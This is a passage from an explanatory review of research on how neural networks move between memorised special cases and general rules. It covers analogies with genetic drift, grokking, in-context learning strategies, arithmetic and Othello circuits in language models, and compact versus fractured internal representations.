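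Chen and colleagues found signs of this collapse in experiments with deep networks, where neurons vanished or became redundant. They also used a simplified linear model to study its effect on generalization, and found a possible explanation for why a long early period with a large learning rate often improves performance on new data.

This resembles the decay of bacterial genomes under drift and is the reverse of what drift should do to animal genomes, where weak selection lets surplus DNA build up. In bacteria, mutation tends to delete DNA, and in gradient descent the noise itself tends to push components toward zero. In both cases, a component with a small benefit can disappear because chance and a built-in bias overwhelm its advantage. The vanished neuron still takes up a place in the network, so noise can simplify the working part of a network while adding to its unused material.

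Noise can also favour general solutions in evolution. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) models populations in which each individual meets a random set of conditions in each generation, much as each training update uses a random batch. Under some further assumptions, this reduces the effective population size, Ne, from N to about N/(1 + V/f²), where f is the average fitness across conditions and V is its variance. If the standard deviation of fitness is half the average, Ne is 20% smaller than N.

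The variation also works against specialists, whose fitness depends heavily on the conditions they meet. In simulations with 128 individuals and 100 possible sets of conditions, the population contained more generalists than one that evolved under the average of all the conditions, but had lower average fitness. The effect was clearest in populations of around a hundred. It also depended on a trade-off in which the genotypes with the highest average fitness varied most in fitness across conditions, because otherwise the fittest genotypes would already be the best generalists.

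Ferretti and colleagues see a parallel with how batches are composed. If each batch comes from a single domain, the gradient fluctuates between batches unless the network uses features that work in every domain. Mixing all domains in each batch hides this difference. How the noise relates to the tasks may therefore matter as much as its overall strength.

### From a noise floor to incoherence

In 2026, some AI alignment researchers extended the analogy to explain why a capable system might remain incoherent, with parts that work against one another. They consider an organism whose parts can themselves evolve. A part may gain by slightly harming the whole. If that harm is smaller than about 1/Ne, selection on the whole organism cannot reliably remove it. Mechanisms that suppress such conflicts also have drawbacks, so some conflict should persist even under strong selection, and coherence should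 increase only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The remaining variation may also help when conditions change. In a neural network, the parts would be circuits, and gradient noise would determine how harmful a conflict must be before training removes it.

The step from organisms to networks is the weakest part of the argument. Some genes can spread at the organism's expense because they make extra copies of themselves. Circuits don't reproduce, and gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the same loss, so training doesn't favor a circuit that harms the rest of the network. A slightly harmful circuit could still persist if the training signal is too weak to correct it, but it wouldn't tend to spread.

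Critics also objected to the claim that evolution preserves variation because it will be useful later. A trait that makes future adaptation easier usually spreads only if it also has an immediate benefit, or at least does no harm. They added that evolutionary algorithms respond differently to noise, so a result about one may not hold for another, let alone for gradient descent. The proponents claim only that such effects are possible. They regard similar equations as weak evidence and give more weight to features that evolution and training share, such as the many changes that have almost no effect.

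The argument is also hard to test in its general form, since it can explain incoherence as tolerated conflict and coherence as successful suppression. A testable version must predict how incoherence varies with something an experimenter controls. For example, if gradient noise protects harmful circuits, larger batches should make a network more coherent, all else equal. The collapse that Chen and colleagues describe could produce the opposite result, because noise would then remove minor circuits instead of protecting them.

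### Predictions for training

Task diversity has no exact counterpart in the theory of genome size, but free energy predicts its effect. In the warehouse example, separate rules took 12 stored numbers per shelf, while the route-finder took 150 plus 2 per shelf. If the data determine each number independently, λ is half the count of stored numbers. With ten shelves, λ is 60 for the rules and 85 for the route-finder, but with twenty it is 120 and 95.

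If both versions fit the data equally well, the rules are therefore more probable with ten shelves and the route-finder with twenty. More data about the same ten shelves would only strengthen the preference for rules, but adding enough shelves would reverse it, because one map and one search procedure serve every shelf. If each new task needed its own solution, more varied tasks would add special cases instead.

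The following predictions take into account the differences between evolution and training. They assume that everything else stays the same and that gradient descent at least roughly follows the Bayesian preference for low free energy.

| Change in training | Unused material | Working special cases |
|---|---|---|
| More data on the same tasks | Little change without regularization | More with small benefits, unless a simpler rule fits equally well |
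| More gradient noise | More idle or duplicate neurons | Fewer with small benefits |
| Stronger weight decay | Less, as unused weights shrink toward zero | Fewer, especially rare ones |
| More diverse tasks | No clear prediction | Fewer if one procedure serves many tasks, more if each needs its own |

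## When does training replace memorised cases with a general rule?

Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later, an effect known as grokking. A standard task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and researchers test whether it can add the rest.

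At first the network answers the training pairs perfectly and fails on most others. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on new pairs rises steeply, often to 100%. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), all 36 small transformers had memorised their training sets by step 250, but none had generalised by step 5,000. By the end of training, 29 had generalised.

A memorised answer works for only one pair of numbers. Networks that have grokked modular addition instead treat each number as an angle and add the angles, so the sum returns to zero after a full turn. Grokking is therefore a small, measurable example of one compact procedure replacing thousands of special cases.

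### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch from memorised cases to a general rule by comparing how much weight each solution needs. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and a higher score for the right answer means more confidence. Once the network gets all the training answers right, greater confidence still lowers the loss, but it usually takes larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When the pressure to lower the loss balances weight decay, efficient circuits end up stronger than inefficient ones.

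On this account, a network groks when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first, and training gradually shifts weight to the general one. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation where two lookup tables with adjustable strengths stood in for the circuits. The general table never took over when they made it less efficient, and test performance improved without a delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

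Whether a memorising circuit or a general one is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. A memorising circuit has to store something new for almost every added example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer for it. Memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general circuit when there are few examples, and larger weights when there are many. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

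Suppose each memorised example adds 2 to the sum of the squared weights, while the general circuit adds 3,000 however many examples there are. Weight decay adds this sum, times a small constant, to the loss. The table gives the penalties for two strengths of weight decay, assuming both circuits answer with equal confidence.

| Examples | Memorising, constant 0.0001 | General, constant 0.0001 | Memorising, constant 0.0002 | General, constant 0.0002 |
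|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,500 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The critical size is 1,500 examples at either strength, because doubling the constant doubles both penalties. With 5,000 examples, doubling the constant raises the general circuit's advantage from 0.7 to 1.4, so the switch should happen sooner. Stronger weight decay should therefore speed up grokking without changing the threshold. The warehouse robot had the same kind of threshold at fifteen shelves, where a procedure with a large fixed size became more compact than a growing list of rules.

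The two circuits perform equally well on the training data, so even a slight penalty favours the smaller one. In genetic programming, by contrast, deleting a special case made the program less accurate, so the size of the length penalty determined which code survived.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They made pure memorisers by giving the training pairs random answers, which no rule can predict. For pure generalisers, they used large training sets and kept only the networks whose scores came almost entirely from the angle-adding method. To reach a given level of confidence, the memorisers needed larger weights as the training set grew, but the generalisers did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with a network's random starting point, so the critical size differs between runs.

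The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The networks had received no new data, but memorising the few remaining examples now required smaller weights than the general rule did. The drop happened at almost exactly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, and they found similar results on other tasks.

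Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six networks settled at partial accuracy on new pairs (83% in one case), a result the researchers call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Semi-grokking is consistent with the theory but does not necessarily follow from it, so ungrokking is stronger evidence.

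### What later work has revised

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures how much of the task the training set must cover before a much smaller network, with about 12,000 weights, generalises. It equates this threshold with the critical dataset size.

The prediction about weight decay holds only when its strength is within a certain range. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths.

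| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Varying weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0 changed the speed of grokking about sixfold but did not change the outcome, as Varma and colleagues predicted. At 2.0 and above, weight decay seems to have interfered with learning itself. The networks with the weakest weight decay may have failed only because they were not trained for long enough. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to weight decay. By that rule, a network that groks after 12,700 steps at 0.1 would need about 127,000 steps at 0.01 and over a million at 0.001.

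Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, suggests instead that memorisation is stable when weight decay is below a critical strength. In a sweep of 384 combinations of settings, nearly all networks grokked when weight decay was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. However, Kataria stopped training after 150,000 steps, so networks that would have grokked later would have looked the same as those that never would. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular arithmetic with no weight decay, which is evidence against a strict minimum strength.

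The weights in those networks also grew throughout training, so a shift to smaller weights cannot be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues knew that grokking could occur without weight decay and called their account incomplete. They suggested that gradient descent is itself biased toward efficient circuits and that weight decay reinforces this bias.

A long delay before a network generalises doesn't prove that it has built a new circuit. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the equations for a linear model, which can only form weighted sums of its inputs. Some combinations of its weights have no effect on the training answers but cause errors on new inputs. Training on the examples doesn't change these combinations, so only weight decay removes them, and it does so slowly. The model groks once they are gone, without learning anything new. *A Spectral Theory of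 Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features and models that learn new ones can show the same relation between delay and weight decay, so the timing alone cannot distinguish them.

Measurements of the weights give better evidence that a network's structure changes. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's weights use. The effective rank of the input weights fell by about 60% between step 4,000 and the end of training in the transformers that grokked, compared with 15–23% in those that only memorised. At step 5,000, the transformers that later grokked were almost indistinguishable from a network with the same weight decay that never did, so most of the simplification came after that point.

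*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the local learning coefficient. Across 100 runs on modular addition, the coefficient peaked after the networks had memorised the data, then fell as they began to generalise. Networks of every width learned to generalise, but the coefficient ended higher in wider networks, so their general solution was not the most compact one available.

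Cullen and colleagues separate the question of which solution has the lower free energy from the question of when training will reach it. The learning coefficient helps answer the first but has so far helped little with the second. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the delay before a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Among the 168 of 500 networks that grokked, the trend was in the expected direction but weak. In a second kind of network, the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

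### Learning a task from its context

Grokking is a switch from memorised cases to a rule. Research on in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, has found switches in both directions.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers in three settings. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the model sees a series of draws and predicts the next one. In the second, each task is a noisy linear relation between inputs and outputs, which the model has to infer from examples. In the third, the model sees a series of labelled items, then labels a distorted copy of one of them. The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks in the training data, which they called task diversity, from a few to thousands.

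A model can solve the urn problem in two ways. It can memorise the training urns, work out which one the draws probably came from, and use that urn's exact proportions. Or it can use a general strategy and estimate the proportions from the draws themselves. With eight types of ball and every mix equally likely beforehand, a type that appeared 3 times in 10 draws has a probability of (3 + 1) ÷ (10 + 8), or 22%, of coming next. The general strategy works for any urn, but it is less accurate than memorisation for an urn the model saw in training.

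Wurgaft and colleagues assume that training weighs the two strategies by how well they predict the data and how complex they are. They write the balance as

log(P_M / P_G) = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

where P_M and P_G are the weights on the memorising and general strategies, and t is the number of training steps. ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss on the training tasks, and ΔC is the extra complexity it requires. To estimate complexity, they wrote each strategy as a program, together with any data it needs, and measured how small standard compression software could make it. The formula has three adjustable constants: γ, α and an exponent that sets how heavily complexity counts.

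They fitted these constants to part of the data from 11 training runs, then compared the formula with the transformers' predictions at other stages of training and levels of diversity. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, input length and task size. In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs on average, and the fit was about as close in the other two settings.

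This is a very good fit for only three constants, but it describes behaviour, not circuits. The researchers also chose settings in which only two strategies matter, and they tested the fit on sequences from tasks the model had trained on. They acknowledge that compressed program length is only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

### Why memorisation can return

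Early in training, t is small and complexity dominates the formula, so the model favours the general strategy. As training continues, evidence accumulates that memorising predicts better, until it outweighs the extra complexity of memorising. At low or middling diversity, a model can therefore learn the general strategy and later switch to memorisation. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

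High diversity delays the return of memorisation for two reasons. A memorising model has to store every task, so ΔC grows with their number. And when the training tasks are numerous enough to resemble the whole range of possible tasks, knowing exactly which ones were in the data gives little advantage, so ΔL shrinks. Setting the formula to zero gives the time of the switch:

t* = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

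If α is 0.5, and doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔC and halves ΔL, then ΔC/ΔL quadruples and the switch comes 16 times later. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the switch time grows faster than the number of tasks. They also found that wider networks memorised more, as if complexity mattered less in them.

In grokking, the network switches from memorising to a general rule, the reverse of the switch in the urn problem. Memorising sums fits the training data no better than calculating them, so the difference in loss (ΔL) is essentially zero and the network eventually settles on the more efficient solution. In the urn problem, memorising gives better predictions on the training tasks, and with enough training this advantage can outweigh any fixed difference in complexity. The free-energy formula implies the same trade-off between loss and complexity.

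*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) identified the circuits behind the two strategies. The tasks were Markov chains, which move between ten states with fixed probabilities. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and counts what came next. The memorising circuit compresses the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers transplanted the summary from one sequence into another, the model predicted the second sequence using the first one's chain.

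They found two diversity thresholds with different causes. Below about 94 chains, the model memorised and never learned the general circuit. This threshold arises because whichever circuit predicts better early on receives most of the training signal. At the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting points either learned the general circuit quickly or failed to learn it in 50,000 steps. Slowing the general circuit's development roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing raised it tenfold.

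The other threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to be a limit on capacity. Between the two thresholds, the model learned the general strategy first and memorised the chains later. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the general strategy to last, because the network cannot store and retrieve so many chains. They extrapolated this figure from how sharply the time to memorisation rose with diversity. Wurgaft and colleagues saw their transformers drift slowly toward memorisation even at high diversity, although their formula allows the switch to be delayed indefinitely. It is still uncertain whether generalisation can become permanent, but it can outlast any practical training run.

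### Is the number of tasks what matters?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general strategy can be an unfinished version of memorisation. They studied kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features, on the linear-regression problem. With little data, the model used the average of the training tasks. With more data, it learned an approximation of the general solution. With even more, theory predicts that it learns the finer details that distinguish individual training tasks and performs worse on new tasks. They observed all three stages in networks with fixed random features.

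Irregularities in how the training tasks are spread out allow memorisation. A large random sample of tasks has fewer irregularities, which is why diversity helps, but a small set can also be regular. Turnbull and Simon trained one fixed-feature network on only four tasks, chosen to balance exactly around zero and spread equally in all three dimensions. The network generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised the tasks after a billion examples.

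They then trained ordinary transformers on 256 tasks and changed only the shape of the spread. When they removed its kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's tails depart from a bell curve's, the transformers kept the general strategy throughout training. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorisation. Because the number of tasks never changed, it is at best a proxy for what the tasks have in common.

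*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar finding, defining diversity as the range of directions that the tasks cover. Suitable diversity let models solve kinds of tasks that were absent from the training data. It also sped up learning, because the models first learned the structure common to all the tasks.

If Turnbull and Simon are right, good performance on new tasks does not by itself show that a network has switched to a separate compact circuit. Gibson and colleagues did find separate circuits in their transformers, so networks can probably generalise with or without such a switch.

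### Data, diversity, time and regularization

Kataria's sweep is the most systematic attempt to separate the conditions for grokking, and Kataria concludes from it that data matter most. Among the 297 networks that grokked, doubling the share of pairs in the training set made grokking about 4.1 times faster. The speedup was 1.6 times from doubling weight decay, 1.4 times from doubling the learning rate, and 1.2 times from doubling network width.

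However, the share of pairs could only rise about threefold, from 30% to 97%, while weight decay rose thirtyfold. Over the full ranges, the fitted formula gives an 11-fold effect for data and a 9-fold effect for weight decay, so the two mattered about equally. They also partly substituted for each other, since weight decay made less difference when data were plentiful.

"More data" means different things in the two lines of research. In modular addition, every additional pair is another case to memorise. In the urn problem, more draws from the same urns are further evidence about the same cases, and the amount of data grows with training time because every sequence is new. The results agree once we account for this difference. More distinct cases favour a general rule if one rule covers them all, while more evidence about the same cases favours memorisation if memorising predicts them better.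 In the solved model of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for example, the loss on new inputs rose during training with 10 training prompts but fell steadily with 100.

Longer training does not by itself consistently favour a general rule over memorisation. In modular addition, it allows a slowly learned general circuit to replace a memorising one, but with in-context learning it allows memorisation to return.

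In both grokking and in-context learning, regularization mostly affects how quickly a network stops memorising or whether it starts again. Varma and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which in-context learning remained strong with weight decay but was replaced by memorised answers without it. The evidence for in-context learning is thinner than for grokking, where many groups have varied weight decay directly.

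These experiments provide less evidence about gradient noise, the condition most like genetic drift. Kataria computed every update from the whole training set, which removed batch noise, and 83% of the completed runs still grokked. The switch therefore does not require batch noise, though noise may be enough to cause a switch in other networks. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that stayed at a partial solution until noise moved it to a better one. That network was too simple to memorise its data, so its sudden improvement did not replace memorised cases.

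### Which general rule?

Even when a network generalises, the training data may not determine which rule it learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. A string such as "(())" is correct, while "))((" has the right number of each bracket in the wrong order. The training data left out all strings of the second kind. A network could therefore score perfectly either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets, and most learned to count.

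Wang and Murfet then estimated how individual training strings affected the learning coefficient of each solution. Strings with correct nesting except for two extra closing brackets at the end made the nesting rule more complex but hardly changed the complexity of the counting rule. Both rules reject these strings, so adding more of them gives no direct evidence for either. Yet when the researchers added more, all 100 retrained networks learned the counting rule. Adding a different kind of string, which both rules also reject, raised the average score on the left-out strings from 31% to 50%. The added strings had changed which rule was simpler, and the networks shifted toward the simpler one.

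All of these tasks are small, and most have just two well-separated solutions. Varma and colleagues expect large language models to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, so these models may not have a single critical dataset size. Learning a general rule also falls short of pursuing a goal, because a network that adds modulo 113 or checks brackets has no outcome to represent and no actions to choose between.

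## Are the skills inside trained networks compact algorithms or collections of heuristics?

A small transformer that has grokked modular addition contains one compact procedure, but that was the only task it was trained on. A language model learns arithmetic as a tiny part of predicting text, alongside thousands of other skills. Researchers found compact representations in several language models and a network trained on a board game, but also many narrow rules that use those representations.

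### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. It treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer in one step instead of digit by digit.

The researchers found the parts of the network that do the arithmetic by activation patching, which replaces one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes the original answer less likely or the other prompt's answer more likely, the component matters. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to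 account for most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active in subtraction when the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other patterns were an even first number, two equal numbers, and a 1 in the hundreds place with a 2 in the units place. The researchers listed such patterns and checked each neuron against them. They counted a neuron as a match if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly fitted the pattern. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one pattern.

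No single rule identifies the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, another to every result from 130 to 160, and a third to every result that ends in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three points.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model depends on such rules by disabling all the neurons that matched one rule at a time. On prompts that fitted the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy usually fell less on other prompts.

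For each prompt, they then disabled neurons from several of the rules it fitted. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from rules that the prompt did not fit. This is stronger evidence that the rules combine, because the researchers could predict from the sum alone which neurons the answer would depend on.

On average, more of these neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the prompts it got wrong.

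The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", midway between an algorithm and memorisation. They acknowledge that they chose the rule types themselves. A search for narrow patterns in single neurons could miss a broader structure that many neurons share.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a structure in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in the closely related Llama3.1-8B. They propose that each model represents a number, a, by a combination of

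a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T defines a circle, and counting up by T goes around it once. A number's position on the T = 10 circle gives its last digit, and its position on the T = 2 circle shows whether it is even. The circles and the straight component together form a generalised helix, which describes any number from 0 to 99 with nine coordinates.

The model can then add by rotation. On the circle for 10, 36 is six-tenths of the way around and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers ending in 5, such as the sum, 95. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), small transformers that have grokked modular addition also add by rotation on several circles at once.

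In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran prompts with one number changed, then replaced the activity for that number with the helix's approximation of the activity for the original number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. The table compares the effect in GPT-J with the effects of restoring the original activity in full and of using an approximation of the same size as the helix, made from the nine directions in which the activity varies most.

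| Task | Helix, share of full effect | General summary, share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, whole part only | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction. The general summary did better than the helix in the other three tasks, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has further structure that the helix leaves out.

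The two accounts of arithmetic are compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 follows a narrow rule, but it could get its information from the sum's position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to individual neurons with helices, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part in a larger mechanism. The models therefore probably have a compact representation of numbers that many specialised neurons share.

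This method seems to work over a limited range in the weaker models. GPT-J answered 80.5% of additions correctly when both numbers were below 100, but only 23% in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300. Pythia-6.9B fell from 77% to 30%, while the two versions of Llama scored 98% and 97%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts. But GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, which a general procedure for addition would not need.

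### A board or a collection of local rules?

There is a similar dispute about networks trained on the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change sides. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, trained only on lists of random legal moves. It never saw a board or the rules, yet more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

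*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that OthelloGPT tracks the board. Li and colleagues first tried to decode whether each square was black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear decoders, which only take weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda and colleagues instead decoded whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, and linear decoders were right more than 99% of the time from the end of layer 4. When they altered this internal board, the network's predictions changed accordingly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar representations of the board in all seven language models that the researchers trained on the game.

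However, Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that OthelloGPT had learned a bag of heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is specific to those squares, although the same principle applies everywhere on the board.

Singh and colleagues measured how common such neurons are by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, trees up to four questions deep accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced well-described neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

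They also disabled the neurons that detect one particular line of discs that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different line did. The effect was therefore specific to the line but usually incomplete, so the network must also have other ways to recognise legal moves.

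The evidence for a board representation and the evidence for local rules concern different parts of the computation. The network has a shared representation of the position, but many separate neurons help update it and pick out legal moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly concludes that a network can have a world model that only partly explains its behaviour.

Some of the repetition may also come from the network's design. A transformer applies the same weights to every move in a game but has no built-in way to apply one rule to every square, so it may need separate neurons for different squares even if it applies the same principle to all of them.

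### Two networks that draw the same skull

If local rules were the best way to perform these tasks, we would have little reason to expect anything more compact. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a case in which a much more orderly solution exists but gradient descent does not find it. The paper compares two networks that draw almost the same picture of a skull.

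One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next set. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and recombined the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, and visitors often changed direction when something interesting appeared.

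Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

Each neuron in these networks has a value for every pixel, so its activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, with no clear symmetry until the final output.

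The networks also respond differently when a single weight is changed slightly. In the evolved network, changing some weights widens the mouth or makes one eye wink, while the rest still looks like a skull. In the trained network, every such change distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

The researchers call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job, such as drawing the two sides of the skull, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. Each duplicated mechanism is a special case that draws a necessary part of the picture.

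Kumar and colleagues suggest that pursuing a single fixed objective causes the fragmentation. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before any image looked like a skull, and later networks built on it. Gradient descent moves directly toward the target, so it can learn the two sides separately. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

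They think something similar may happen in language models. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both at once, so it may develop one way of adding for calculus problems and another for everyday counting.

### Is the comparison fair?

The experiment is very small, and training on a single picture puts little pressure on a network to represent symmetry in general. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but it might also add fragments while lowering the loss. They also checked whether the trained network looked orderly when they examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones, but the disorder remained.

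The target also favoured the evolved network. The skull was that network's own output, so an orderly way to draw it was certain to exist. The researchers note that people tend to find symmetrical pictures attractive, so Picbreeder visitors' choices probably selected for regularity. Gradient descent had no such guidance, since its loss measured only how closely the pixels matched.

The evolved network also used few of the possible connections between its layers, while the trained network could use them all. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the evolved wiring pattern, gave the other weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. After training, some of the internal patterns were symmetrical, but the result was fragile and less orderly than the evolved network.

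They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that behaved like others in the same layer, retraining the network each time. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns clearer. To measure how orderly the network was, they changed each remaining weight slightly and had an image-recognition model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard pruning methods scored zero on this test, while theirs scored above zero. For each picture, the score was highest at a particular number of layers. Gradient descent can therefore find partly orderly solutions, but only with suitable wiring and depth.

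Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and a fixed target but added a penalty for irregularity. A second network tries to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers rescale the activity first, so the main network can't reduce the penalty simply by making its activity weaker.

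With this penalty, some networks that drew a butterfly had more symmetrical internal patterns, but the results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body less accurately. One version also had many near-duplicate neurons, so greater regularity did not mean fewer parts. In a separate test, a small transformer grokked modular division about 12 times sooner with the most effective version of the penalty than with weight decay alone.

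Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull study. Their new result suggests that the lack of pressure toward regularity explains the disorder better than the fixed target does. Clune and colleagues' earlier experiments are consistent with this, since their networks became modular when selection penalized connections but not when it rewarded only performance.

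### Forcing most weights to zero

A more direct way to get compact circuits is to limit the number of connections. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In one model, the circuit for the quotation task had nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the place where the text ends. Across the tasks, disabling the small circuits severely damaged performance, while disabling everything else did not.

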